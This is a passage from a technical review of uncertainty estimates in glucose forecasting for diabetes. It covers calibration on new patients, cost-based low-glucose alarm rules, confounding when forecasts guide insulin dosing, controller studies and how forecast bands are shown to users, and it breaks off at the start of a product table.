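The two largest deteriorations come from the two smallest datasets. In Broll and Dubosson, each random choice set aside only one person, so each result depends on two people at most, and replacing one of them could change it completely. The random starting weights also affected the results. On the new Dubosson patients, Gluformer's error averaged 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs.

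Weinstock is the most useful dataset for type 1 diabetes, with about 19 new people in each choice of test group and roughly ten days of readings from each person. Gluformer's calibration error rose only from 0.08 to 0.09 on these new people, although its typical RMSE rose by 13%. That is encouraging, but the new people closely resembled the training group: they took part in the same study, wore the same type of sensor and belonged to a group with an average age of 68. The result doesn't show how the model would perform for a ten-year-old or with a different sensor.

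On Colás, the test on known patients used only the end of each record, while the test on new patients used whole records. Comparing them mixes the effect of new patients with the effect of different hours, so the 30% improvement doesn't mean that the network worked better on new patients than on those it had trained on.

Gluformer also lost some of its advantage over simpler methods when tested on new patients. For known patients, its calibration error was lower than that of ARIMA, a classical statistical method, on four of the five datasets. For new patients, ARIMA had the lower error on three, although two of those were Broll and Dubosson. Sergazinov and colleagues conclude that neural networks generalise better than the simple methods, but that conclusion is about forecast accuracy rather than calibration.

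Other results in *GlucoBench* also show that a more accurate method can be worse calibrated. On the known Hall patients, a network called Latent ODE had the lowest RMSE of all the methods, at 7.13 mg/dL, but also the highest calibration error, at 0.30.

#### A wearable that estimates current glucose

A related study shows more clearly how much worse a model can perform on a different person. Prakash, Jelinek and Atef (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation*, estimated current glucose from the skin's electrical conductance and an optical measurement of blood flow, both taken at the wrist. They used 3,348 short recordings from ten adults with type 1 diabetes and compared each estimate with a CGM reading.

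The network used Monte Carlo dropout to produce a σ for each estimate. Prakash and colleagues then set aside 10% of the training data and used it to scale the σ values into 95% conformal intervals.

| Test | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of recordings | 95.7% | 14.7 mg/dL | 3.1 mg/dL |
| Each person left out in turn | 90.6% | 51.5 mg/dL | 16.8 mg/dL |

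The random split put recordings from the same person in both training and test data, sometimes only minutes apart. The second test used none of the tested person's recordings to train the model or set the interval width. The intervals averaged 51.5 mg/dL wide, so one centered on an estimate of 95 would run from about 69 to 121. They still missed the actual value almost twice as often as they should have.

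The recordings that set the scale came from people in the training group, so the extra width probably came from a larger dropout σ for the new person. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should grow for someone outside the training group, but this one didn't grow enough. A Gaussian head doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so its σ might not have grown at all.

Some of the study's numbers don't fit together. Prakash and colleagues trained the network on patients 1 to 8 and reported an average error of 5.6 mg/dL for patients 9 and 10. When they left out one person at a time, the errors for the same two people were 16 and 17 mg/dL, even though the network was trained on one more person. They also reported that the original dropout bands covered 94% of readings with an average σ of 1 mg/dL, which means the bands extended about 2 mg/dL either way on average. Yet only about 80% of the estimates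 were within 5 mg/dL of the reading. The general direction of the result is plausible, but the exact coverage figures need confirmation.

### Why thousands of forecasts can be weak evidence

Tan and McBeth's test data contain at least 20,000 glucose readings, but the forecasts made from them are not independent. Each 30-minute forecast involves 42 readings, 36 in the input and 6 in the outcome, and shares 41 of them with the next forecast. If someone eats without logging the meal, several forecasts in a row will miss for the same reason, and the test will count each miss separately.

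Differences between people limit the evidence further. Suppose the true coverage of a 95% band varies between patients with a standard deviation of *s*. For *P* patients and the equivalent of *N* independent readings in total, the standard error of the measured coverage is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{P} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{N}}$$

More readings from the same people shrink only the second term. The table assumes an *s* of 6 percentage points and one independent reading an hour.

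| Test data | If every reading were independent | Allowing for related readings | Also allowing for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, 2.8 days each | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 person, 7 days | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |

Observed coverage of 89% in one person would be unremarkable even if the average over all patients were 95%. With 25 people the average is fairly precise, but an individual patient's coverage can still be far from it. Reporting coverage for each patient would reveal this. Tan and McBeth compare accuracy patient by patient and show that forecasts were visibly riskier for one person than for another, but they report calibration only for the whole group.

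The last column also assumes that the test patients are new to the network, which Tan and McBeth's were not.

### The missing results on lows

None of these studies reports how often the intervals contained the actual reading when glucose was already low or when the forecast was close to 70 mg/dL, and average coverage can't show this. In the wearable study, about 310 readings fell outside their intervals when Prakash and colleagues left out each person in turn. Only 168 readings were below 70 mg/dL, so the intervals could have missed all of them without changing the reported coverage.

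Only 15% of the low readings had an estimate in zones A or B of the Clarke error grid, compared with 99% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. This suggests that many low readings fell outside their predicted intervals, but Prakash and colleagues don't report how many. A fair test of coverage would group the results by the estimate rather than by the reading, and they don't report that either.

Tan and McBeth evaluated the predicted probabilities of low glucose with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a low occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. At 30 minutes, the evidential transformer scored 0.015, the dropout networks 0.018 to 0.020, and the ridge regression 0.021. At 60 minutes, the evidential transformer scored 0.026 and the others 0.032 to 0.035.

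These scores show that the evidential transformer's probabilities were better overall, but a serious fault in the forecasts that matter most may barely affect them, because most of the score comes from the many occasions when a low was unlikely. Suppose 3% of forecasts give a 60% chance of a low, and a low follows only 40% of them. Correcting those probabilities would improve the Brier score by 0.03 × 0.2², or 0.0012, which is less than half the difference between the evidential transformer and the best dropout network.

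Tan and McBeth also used the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the probabilities separated lows from other readings. The evidential transformer scored 0.94 at 30 minutes and 0.85 at 60. This measure depends only on the ranking of the probabilities, so halving them all would not change the score.

The tests have not counted how often lows followed when the network gave them a chance of about 5%, 20% or 50%. Measuring a true frequency of 20% with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 64 independent occasions. A group of 25 people might provide that many in a few days, but most individuals would not. Researchers would need months of readings from each person to check the probabilities for one patient, or separately for nights and for the hours after a bolus.

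## Using the forecast distribution for alarms and insulin doses

The predicted mean and variance give a probability of low glucose, which an alarm or a pump has to turn into an action. The right cut-off for an alarm depends on how much worse a missed low is than a false alarm. Dosing is harder because the dose changes the glucose level that the network was predicting.

### A cost-based alarm rule

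For a normal forecast, the chance of a reading below 70 mg/dL is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{70-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Let C_false be the harm of an unnecessary alarm and C_miss the harm that a warning would have prevented. An alarm is unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_false. The expected cost of silence is *p* C_miss. The alarm should sound when silence costs more, which rearranges to

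$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed low costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Here is the rule applied to a forecast of 95 mg/dL, with costs in units of one false alarm:

| σ | Chance of a low | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.8% | 0.43 | 0.95 | Stay silent |
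| 25 | 15.9% | 1.43 | 0.84 | Sound the alarm |

The 10% rule is equivalent to sounding the alarm whenever μ is below 70 + 1.28σ, which is 89 mg/dL for a σ of 15 and 102 mg/dL for a σ of 25. If the correct σ is 25 and the network outputs 15, the person gets no warning when μ is between those two values. For any threshold under 50%, a σ that is too small can only remove alarms.

Tan and McBeth suggest using the uncertainty band to trigger the alarm. In one example, the forecast was climbing away from 70 although the sensor readings had already dropped below it, but the one-σ band still reached into the low range. If the forecast distribution is normal, an alarm that sounds when the one-σ band touches 70 has a threshold of a 15.9% predicted probability of a low. That threshold is right if a missed low is about five times as bad as a false alarm. With a two-σ band, the threshold is 2.3%, which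 is right if a missed low is about 43 times as bad.

They would set the final threshold by choosing the share of lows the alarm must catch (its sensitivity) and an acceptable rate of false alarms. At 30 minutes, their networks without an uncertainty output had a sensitivity of 0.77 to 0.80, while the evidential networks reached 0.94. Some of this gain may come from sounding more alarms. The ridge regression, whose bands were too wide, also reached 0.94, although its probabilities separated lows from other readings less well.

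The harm of a missed low relative to that of a false alarm varies between people and over the day. For someone who lives alone and no longer feels lows, the ratio might be 30, which gives an alarm threshold of about 3%. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop responding to them. Even if the predicted probabilities are correct, nine in ten alarms raised at a predicted chance of 10% are false.

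The rule also assumes that each forecast is the last chance to warn. If a possible low is half an hour away and a new reading is due in five minutes, waiting for that reading may be better than sounding an alarm that may be false. *p* also applies only to a single moment, so calculating the chance of a low at some point in the next hour requires a joint distribution of glucose levels across that hour.

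### Acting only when σ is small

Acting only on narrow forecasts can suppress alarms for predicted lows. For example, if an alarm sounds only when the forecast is below 70 and σ is below 15, it will miss low forecasts with a σ of 15 or more.

| Forecast | σ | Chance of a low | Narrow forecasts only | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6 | 91% | Alarm | Alarm |
| 62 | 20 | 66% | Silence | Alarm |
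| 95 | 25 | 16% | Silence | Alarm |
| 95 | 8 | 0.1% | Silence | Silence |
| 140 | 25 | 0.3% | Silence | Silence |

The second row shows the worst failure. A low is more likely than not, but the alarm doesn't sound because the forecast is uncertain. The forecast in the last row is also wide, but no action is needed. A cut-off on σ can't separate these cases because it ignores how far the forecast is from 70.

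Withholding an uncertain forecast, which developers sometimes call abstaining, still has consequences for the patient. If an alarm program abstains, the person hears nothing, and the expected harm is the same as if the program had decided against a warning. If a dosing program abstains, the pump still has to do something, such as continue or stop the usual background insulin. Stopping it lowers the risk of low glucose now but raises the risk of high glucose later.

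Withholding uncertain forecasts can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system withholds the 10% of forecasts with the largest σ, and 40% of all lows follow those forecasts. Its accuracy on the remaining forecasts may be excellent, but it can catch at most 60% of the lows.

It is more useful to respond to uncertain forecasts with a separate action, such as requesting a fingerstick. Suppose a fingerstick is 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm, reveals for certain whether a low is coming, and allows the person to prevent it. If a missed low is still nine times as bad as a false alarm, requesting a fingerstick gives the lowest expected harm when the chance of a low is between 3% and 70%. A real fingerstick can't show what glucose will be over the next half hour, so the true range is narrower, but the reading can correct a sensor error that σ leaves out.

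If a program uses σ to decide when to request a check, σ must be larger for clinically risky forecasts. Tan and McBeth measured the rank correlation between σ and the zones of the Diabetes Technology Society error grid. For the evidential transformer at 30 minutes, it was 0.21, compared with 0.68 between σ and the size of the error. The 0.21 understates how well σ ranked forecasts by risk, because 96.8% of them were in zone A, the lowest-risk zone. With so many ties, even a σ that ranked every risky forecast above every safe one would give a correlation of only about 0.30.

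### Whether smaller forecast errors give better alarms

Namazi and Shakeri tested alarms on records from four clinical trials of automated insulin delivery, using only patients whose data had not been used to train the forecasters. They defined a low as three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL. An alarm sounded when any forecast for the next hour fell below a cut-off. The program then waited at least an hour before sounding another.

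Each forecaster's cut-off was tuned on separate patients to give about two false alarms per person per day. On the test patients, the trained forecasters gave 1.9 to 2.8. The table shows the 60-minute RMSE in mg/dL, followed by the share of lows for which an alarm sounded at least 15 minutes ahead. GRU and AttenGluco are neural networks, and DLinear is a simple linear forecaster.

| Trial (ages) | GRU | AttenGluco | DLinear | Repeat the last reading |
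|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 (14–71) | 22.3; 89% | 22.0; 89% | 23.1; 92% | 27.9; 75% |
| DCLP5 (6–13) | 30.7; 55% | 31.1; 60% | 35.0; 53% | 37.9; 43% |
| PEDAP (2–5) | 29.5; 50% | 30.0; 48% | 34.3; 40% | 37.7; 30% |
| IOBP2 (6–79) | 24.1; 79% | 24.2; 80% | 26.4; 86% | 31.2; 67% |

Methods with smaller errors generally gave better alarms. Across the eight methods with both scores, the rank correlation between low RMSE and early warning was 0.71 in DCLP3, 0.81 in DCLP5 and 0.86 in PEDAP, but only about 0.44 in IOBP2. DLinear gave the most early warnings in DCLP3 and IOBP2 without raising more false alarms, but a developer choosing by RMSE would have rejected it because its errors were larger than those of either network in the table.

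Alarms performed worse than average for lows that began within 30 minutes after a bolus. Over all trained forecasters and trials, they gave 15 minutes' notice of 49.5% of these lows, compared with 67.6% of other lows. The percentage was lower for lows after a bolus in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, though the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 19.

These lows are hard to warn about partly because of their timing. To give 15 minutes' notice of a low that starts 10 minutes after a bolus, the alarm has to sound 5 minutes before the bolus. The new bolus is also unlikely to be the main cause of a low that starts so soon, because rapid-acting insulin has its peak effect after around 75 minutes (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016, *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*). An earlier dose may often be responsible.

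All of these alarms used point forecasts. A fixed cut-off on the forecast is equivalent to the probability rule with a fixed σ. For example, a cut-off of 89 matches the probability rule when σ is 15. This cut-off triggers an alarm for a forecast of 85 with a σ of 8, when the chance of a low is 3%, but not for a forecast of 95 with a σ of 25, when the chance is 16%. A learned σ should help in both cases, but none of the studies discussed here has tested this by comparing the two kinds of alarm on the same network at the same number of false alarms per day.

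### Whether better calibration gives better alarms

Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework*, compared three networks on records from 736 people with type 1 diabetes. The networks used six hours of glucose history to predict the probability of a low (any reading below 70 mg/dL) or a high (any reading above 180 mg/dL) in the next 30, 60 or 120 minutes. They output this probability directly, without a mean or variance. The group tested the networks on five sets of patients in turn, making about 5.5 million predictions.

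The calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the lows that an alarm caught and the other occasions on which it stayed silent. These are the results for a low within 120 minutes:

| Network | Calibration error | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM–transformer, glucose history only | 0.185 | 0.770 |
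| Network that adds clinical data | 0.172 | 0.754 |
| Network that also carries a memory between predictions | 0.163 | 0.760 |

The worst-calibrated network had the highest balanced accuracy. The differences were small, and with only five test sets, the group's statistical test could not have reached the usual significance level whatever the results. The study therefore gives no evidence that better calibration improved the alarms, but it can't rule that out.

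The calibration errors are very large. A low followed only 11% of these predictions, so a program that always predicted 11% would have had almost no calibration error. A likely cause is that Khokhar and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training. If lows had as much total weight as all other outcomes, the program would predict 47% when the true chance was 10%, and 10% when the true chance was only 1.4%. Highs followed nearly half of the predictions, so they needed little reweighting, and their calibration error stayed below 0.026.

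Such a distortion does not necessarily make an alarm worse, because it leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged. Khokhar and colleagues chose each network's threshold on held-out data, which largely compensates for the distortion. The order is also unchanged if a Gaussian forecast has the right mean but a σ that is always half the correct size. An alarm set at a predicted probability of 0.5% then sounds on the same occasions as one set at a true probability of 10%.

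Tuning the threshold can't compensate for a σ that is too small after meals but accurate at night, because the two periods would need different thresholds. Tuning also doesn't correct the probability that an app displays. A developer who applies the 10% rule without tuning needs predicted probabilities near 10% to be accurate.

The tuning also has to reflect how harmful a missed low is compared with a false alarm. Khokhar and colleagues maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of lows caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 score. Their scores for lows were about 0.79 at 30 minutes and 0.61 at 120, which correspond to thresholds of roughly 39% and 30%. Those thresholds are right only if a missed low is about 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm at 30 minutes and about 2.3 times as harmful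 at 120. The group warns that its thresholds are not clinical alarm settings.

No alarm threshold helps if the network hasn't learned to predict the event. Villalonga (2026), in *Group-Based Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes*, trained LSTM networks on data from individual patients, groups of similar patients, and all patients. For people with well-controlled glucose, the individual networks failed to predict severe lows because those people's records contained too few of them. Training on a group of similar patients avoided the problem. A σ learned from one of these individual records would also be based on too few severe lows.

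Khokhar and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain predictions to a person for review. Their three networks disagreed on whether to sound an alarm in 1.3% of predictions for lows within 30 minutes and 3.9% of those for lows within 120 minutes. The researchers didn't test whether the disagreements marked wrong predictions. A reviewer would also have to respond before the low began, which is hard to arrange at night.

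### Why a new dose invalidates the forecast

A pump that uses a forecast to choose insulin faces a causal problem, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated on past records. The argument has three premises:

1. The network learned what followed each glucose history when patients and pumps dosed as usual.
2. Its mean and variance therefore describe the outcome under usual dosing.
3. A controller that chooses a different dose departs from usual dosing.

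It follows that μ and σ don't describe the result of the new dose. In symbols, a network that receives only the history *x* learns an average over the usual doses *u*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(u \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, u)$$

The controller needs the distribution of *y* after it sets one particular dose, whatever the patient would usually have done.

Suppose a person almost always takes 2 units of insulin when their glucose is 200 mg/dL. With a correction factor of 35 mg/dL per unit, their glucose a few hours later averages 130, with a standard deviation of 15. A network trained on these records forecasts 130 with a σ of 15. If a controller gives no insulin because of this forecast, glucose stays near 200, more than four σ above the forecast. The σ was correct for the records, where the person consistently corrected high readings, but it doesn't apply when the controller withholds the dose.

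Alarms have a milder form of the same problem. If someone usually eats when their glucose falls quickly, their records contain many falls that levelled off, and the network learns to predict a small chance that similar falls will lead to a low. If the person then stops watching their glucose because they rely on the alarm, the predicted chance is too small.

### Forecasters that take the planned dose as an input

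If the network receives the planned dose as well as the history, it can forecast a different outcome for each option. These forecasts can help in choosing a dose if the network has learned the real effect of insulin. That effect is difficult to learn from ordinary dosing records, because people take large doses before large meals and pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is rising.

Namazi and Shakeri's simulator tests show how strong this confounding can be. The virtual patients' pumps followed a version of Control-IQ, a commercial dosing program, and each forecaster received the planned insulin as an input. Namazi and Shakeri also used the forecasts to choose among nine levels of background insulin or 14 boluses, picking the option with the lowest average glucose risk over four hours.

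| | Background insulin | Bolus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of insulin with later glucose in ordinary records | +0.45 | +0.46 |
| Correlation when the researchers changed the insulin | −0.93 | −0.90 |
| Effects with the right direction, by forecaster | 5–10% | 48–86% |
| Best option chosen, by the most successful forecaster | 11% of episodes | 31% of episodes |
| Best option chosen, by one fixed choice for everyone | 48% of episodes | 48% of episodes |

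The third row leaves out DLinear, which doesn't respond to insulin. In the ordinary records, each extra unit of background insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, but in the controlled changes each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. A forecaster that had learned the relationship in the ordinary records would be wrong about insulin's effect by 77 mg/dL per unit.

A classical statistical model predicted the direction of bolus effects best, at 86%, but chose the best bolus in only 6% of episodes. The comparison with a fixed choice is somewhat unfair, because Namazi and Shakeri picked that choice after seeing the test results. They also caution that a four-hour window may favour large doses, since it leaves out later lows.

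They tested only point forecasts, but adding a variance output would not remove the confounding. In ordinary records, the misleading relationship helps predict glucose, so it reduces the errors from which the network learns σ. A calibration test on the same kind of records would not detect this problem, because the error appears only when a controller departs from usual dosing.

More records of the same kind may not help much. A pump that calculates its dose from recent glucose seldom gives different doses when recent glucose is the same, so the network has few examples to compare. Where doses do differ, the reason may be something the network doesn't receive, such as a meal the person announced. Small random changes to doses, within safe limits, would provide more such examples. Another option, which Namazi and Shakeri call promising, is to build the physiology of insulin into the model.

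### How σ limits a dose

If a forecaster does predict the effect of insulin correctly, a controller could choose the largest dose that keeps the chance of a low under 1%. That requires a predicted mean of at least 70 + 2.33σ mg/dL. Suppose a person's predicted mean glucose in a few hours is 180 mg/dL without a correction dose, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 35 mg/dL.

| σ the controller uses | Lowest acceptable mean | Largest dose | Chance of a low if the correct σ is 20 |
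|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 2.5 units | 12% |
| 20 | 117 | 1.8 units | 1% |
| 30 | 140 | 1.1 units | under 0.1% |

If the predicted σ is half the correct value, the controller gives about 0.7 units too much insulin, and the risk of low glucose is 12 times what the developer intended.

The correct σ also depends on the dose, because nobody knows exactly how strongly a person will respond to insulin. If the effect per unit has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, a dose of *u* units adds 100*u*² to the variance. If σ is 20 mg/dL before this addition, the added variance lowers the largest acceptable dose from 1.8 to about 1.5 units. A network trained on records where the dose hardly varied would have little chance to learn this extra variance.

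### Controllers tested in simulation

TSODE, the controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, combines a learned dosing policy with a forecaster trained on the Gaussian NLL. The policy proposes a bolus of up to 3 units, based on which doses earned the highest rewards in earlier simulated days. The forecaster then takes that bolus as an input and predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes.

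A safety filter checks that predicted glucose is high enough and isn't falling too fast, with a margin for forecast error. If the proposed dose fails, the program reduces it to the largest amount that passes, or gives none if no dose passes. It then applies fixed limits on active insulin and late-night doses.

In the published description, the margins come from past forecast errors, with no mention of scaling them by σ. If σ doesn't scale them, a forecast with a σ of 8 gets the same margin as one with a σ of 25. The check's 30-minute window is another weakness because insulin's effect peaks at about 75 minutes, so most of the harm from an excessive bolus would come later. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when large doses are most likely.

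The test used virtual adults, with 30 days for learning and 14 for evaluation. Each adult ate the same meals at the same times every day.

| Controller | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% |
| Standard feedback controller | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Predictive controller with the same kind of learning but no learned uncertainty | 75.9% | 23.1% |

The abstract reports 87.9% time in range for TSODE, averaged over the three adults with individual results rather than the whole group. Under TSODE, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for more than two hours a day, over twice the limit of 4% of the day that the American Diabetes Association recommends for many adults. Under the other controllers, it was below 70 for more than five hours a day, so they were weak baselines.

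The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the predicted variance, because the predictive controller differs from TSODE in its forecaster and constraints as well as its treatment of uncertainty. A more direct test would compare TSODE with its learned σ, with a constant σ, and without the filter.

Laguna Sanz, Doyle and Dassau (2017), in *An Enhanced Model Predictive Control for the Artificial Pancreas*, used recent forecast errors instead of a predicted variance. Their controller chooses insulin doses by penalising forecasts outside a target range and departures from the usual dose, and it adjusts those penalties according to the accuracy of its recent forecasts. In simulations with and without announced meals, this reduced the time below 70 mg/dL compared with controllers that used fixed penalties, while average glucose and time in range stayed similar.

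A controller of this kind can become more cautious when its model fits a patient badly, for example when a model trained on adults is used for a child. Nothing in NLL training makes σ increase for such a patient. But the controller reacts only after the forecasts have been wrong, while a learned σ can increase before the first error if the inputs show that glucose is becoming harder to predict, so the two methods could complement each other.

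Licini, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a predictive controller that bases its safety margins on the confidence of its estimate of the patient's current state. It tightens its glucose and insulin limits by those margins. For example, with a lower glucose limit of 70 mg/dL and a margin of 15 mg/dL, such a controller would plan to keep glucose above 85 mg/dL.

### Controllers tested on patients

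Bequette and colleagues developed a controller that estimates when the person is likely to eat and how uncertain future glucose is. It chooses the insulin dose with the lowest expected risk, counting low glucose as more harmful than high glucose, and keeps the chance of low glucose small. It estimates uncertainty from several explicit models and typical meal patterns, not from a neural network's variance output.

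The team tested versions of the controller on ten people in hospital, who ate five meals with no meal information given to the controller, and later on 15 people in supervised hotel studies. One hotel participant's glucose rose very fast after a meal, and the controller gave too much insulin. The participant then exercised and needed extra carbohydrate to treat the resulting low. Responses varied widely even though everyone ate and exercised on nearly the same schedule.

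These studies show that a controller can use forecast uncertainty with real patients under supervision. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review of controllers that don't need meal announcements, credits the uncertainty forecasts with improving safety. Measuring that improvement would require a trial of the same controller with and without these forecasts, and Bequette and colleagues don't report one.

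The review also describes controllers that give an early bolus when a meal seems likely and scale the dose to the estimated probability. Accounting for uncertainty can therefore increase insulin as well as reduce it. If the meal never comes, the person has extra insulin and no carbohydrate to match it, so overestimating the probability of a meal can cause lows.

A randomised trial has also used a neural forecaster as a safety feature. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes this crossover study by Jacobs and colleagues, which compared two exercise-aware controllers in adults with type 1 diabetes. Both stopped insulin when an LSTM predicted low glucose. Over 76 hours, participants spent 0.96% of the time below 70 mg/dL with one controller and 1.30% with the other. Because both controllers had this feature,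 the trial can't show how many lows it prevented. The review doesn't mention a predicted variance.

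## Showing confidence to patients and clinicians, and what regulators require

A controller can use a predicted mean and variance directly, but a person needs them displayed, whether as a shaded band, a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or just an alert. Each of these displays omits part of the predicted distribution, and a user who guesses the missing part wrongly can be harmed.

### Reading a band, a percentage or a label

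Suppose a network forecasts 95 mg/dL for half an hour from now, with a σ of 15. If the predicted distribution is right, the chance of a reading below 70 is about 5%. A developer could draw the forecast in any of these ways:

| Band | Range | Chance of a reading below the band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 to 105 mg/dL | 25% |
| 80% | 76 to 114 mg/dL | 10% |
| 95% | 66 to 124 mg/dL | 2.5% |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the 50% band makes it look much more certain. A user who doesn't know the percentage can't tell how likely glucose is to fall outside the band.

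Treating the edge of a band as a limit is dangerous. The 80% band stops at 76, but about one such forecast in 20 ends in a low, which a reader who took 76 as the minimum would think impossible. The percentage also applies only to a single moment, so the chance that glucose leaves an 80% band at some point in two hours is usually above 20%.

Patients can also mistake a narrow band for a sign that it is safe to take insulin. If the forecast is 220 mg/dL with a σ of 8, the 95% band runs from 204 to 236, which may seem to call for a correction dose. The band shows where glucose is likely to be if the patient behaves as usual, not the effect of an extra dose. Insulin still active from lunch may bring glucose down after the forecast ends, and a second dose would then cause a low. The band may also surround a false reading, as could have happened with the faulty sensors that Abbott reported in 2025.

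A percentage is unclear unless it comes with a specific event and period. "A 20% chance of a low" could refer to the reading in exactly 30 minutes or to any reading before then, and "low" could mean below 70 or below the user's own alarm limit. "80% confidence" is even vaguer. It could mean that the band should contain 80% of readings, that glucose has an 80% chance of staying out of the low range, or that 80% of past forecasts were accurate.

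Readers may also mistake a "high confidence" label for reassurance. An app that bases the label on a small σ would show it for a forecast of 95 with a σ of 8, when a low is very unlikely, and for a forecast of 62 with a σ of 6, when a low is very likely.

### What people have done with glucose forecasts

GlucOracle is a phone app that forecasts glucose after a meal for people with type 2 diabetes. Users enter fingerstick measurements, a photo of the meal and a rough estimate of its nutritional content, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Diabetes App Forecasts Blood Sugar Levels*. The app starts forecasting after a week of use. It runs a physiological model and corrects it after each new measurement using data assimilation, a technique from weather forecasting.

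*Personal Health Oracle* (2019) describes a pilot test with two groups. One came from an online diabetes community whose members knew a lot about diabetes and technology. The other came from a poorer community with high rates of diabetes, low literacy and little experience of apps. People in both groups found the forecasts useful for changing the meal in front of them and for planning later ones. The pilot did not establish when an app should show a forecast, in what form, or what it should focus on. A wrong forecast about a meal usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary change of food, so the stakes are lower than in insulin dosing.

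The accuracy of the method depended heavily on timing. *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation* compares two physiological models with two certified diabetes educators on 14 meals from each of two people. Converted from mean squared errors, the typical errors were:

| Forecast | Two models | Two educators |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, one hour after the meal | 44 and 49 mg/dL | 26 and 29 mg/dL |
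| Person 1, two hours after | 17 and 23 mg/dL | 30 and 30 mg/dL |
| Person 2, two hours after | 24 and 32 mg/dL | 18 and 22 mg/dL |

The educators had smaller errors than the models in two of the three comparisons, although the paper concludes that the models compared favourably. For the first person, the models' errors were much larger at one hour than at two. In the first two hours after food, a model's forecast can change by 100 mg/dL within 15 minutes, so a small mistake in timing produces a large error. Fourteen meals are very few, but the result shows why a band shouldn't automatically widen with the horizon and may need to be widest around the glucose peak.

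*Pictures Worth a Thousand Words* (2018) reports focus groups with 13 participants on how to draw such forecasts. Participants relied on simple rules of thumb and tended to react to problems rather than plan ahead. The designs that worked best combined familiar metaphors with words, numbers and colours, which conveyed authority and encouraged action. But people who use rules of thumb may reduce an uncertainty band to a simple rule ("above 70, so I'm fine"), and an authoritative design could strengthen that mistake.

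#### How users come to trust an alert

In *Enabling trust and agency in predictive glucose alerting*, Venugopalan, King and colleagues (2025) followed six people with type 1 diabetes, aged 20 to 27, for five months. Their app, BeaGL, fits a straight line to the past 30 minutes of CGM readings and extends it by 15 minutes. It displays the current and predicted values, without a range around the prediction, and sends an alert if the predicted value crosses a threshold. The team chose a straight line over a neural network so that users could understand it.

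Participants checked the alerts before trusting them. Some did nothing after an alert to see whether it was right, and one did the calculation by hand. Another waited out the 15 minutes, found the alerts accurate and "stopped worrying about fluctuations after this".

A few successes are weak evidence, though. If only 80% of alerts are correct, the first five will all be correct about a third of the time. Likewise, a 95% band that actually contains only 80% of readings will contain all of the first five independent readings about a third of the time. Users can't judge calibration from a few days of experience, so they have to rely on someone else's measurements.

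When the team let participants choose their own alert thresholds, the settings for high glucose ranged from 180 to 400 mg/dL, and only one person kept the original settings. Participants found the biohazard symbol on the first alerts frightening, so the team replaced it with a dog. All six spent less time below 70 mg/dL, above 250 mg/dL or both, but the study had no comparison group and was too small to test these changes statistically. Four participants also had pumps that adjusted insulin automatically.

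None of these studies was designed to test whether people make safer choices when they see a range instead of a single line. That would take a trial that randomly assigns people to one of the two displays, uses the same forecasts for both, and records what people eat and inject.

#### Benefits that depend on an ideal user

Estimates of larger benefits come from simulation. *Clinical Usage and Potential Benefits of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring Predict App* (Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Roche's SmartGuide Predict app on ten virtual adults with type 1 diabetes. Over 30 simulated days, the app's warnings of lows predicted within 30 minutes reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 92% compared with no alerts, and by 47% compared with ordinary threshold alerts. A separate bedtime warning reduced overnight time below 70 mg/dL by 37%.

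The virtual adults ate 15 g of carbohydrate immediately after every warning. Real users may be asleep, doubt the warning or, like some BeaGL participants, ignore it on purpose. Five of the nine authors work for Roche, which sponsored the article. The article calls for further studies, including some with real-world data. It also cites a survey in which people with diabetes expected such forecasts to reduce their distress and their fear of lows, but the respondents were judging hypothetical scenarios.

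The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* describes another simulation of how adults with type 1 diabetes might respond to predictive alerts. Time below range fell by 2.9 percentage points and low-glucose alarms fell by 67%. These results, too, assume that people respond as modelled.

Evidence from everyday use has its own bias. Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, studied 1,424 people who had moved to the Dexcom G6 sensor from an older model without predictive alerts. The team, all from Dexcom, left out anyone who had turned the new alert off, so the results exclude people who may have done so because of false alarms.

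### What current products display

| Product or feature | Looks ahead | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
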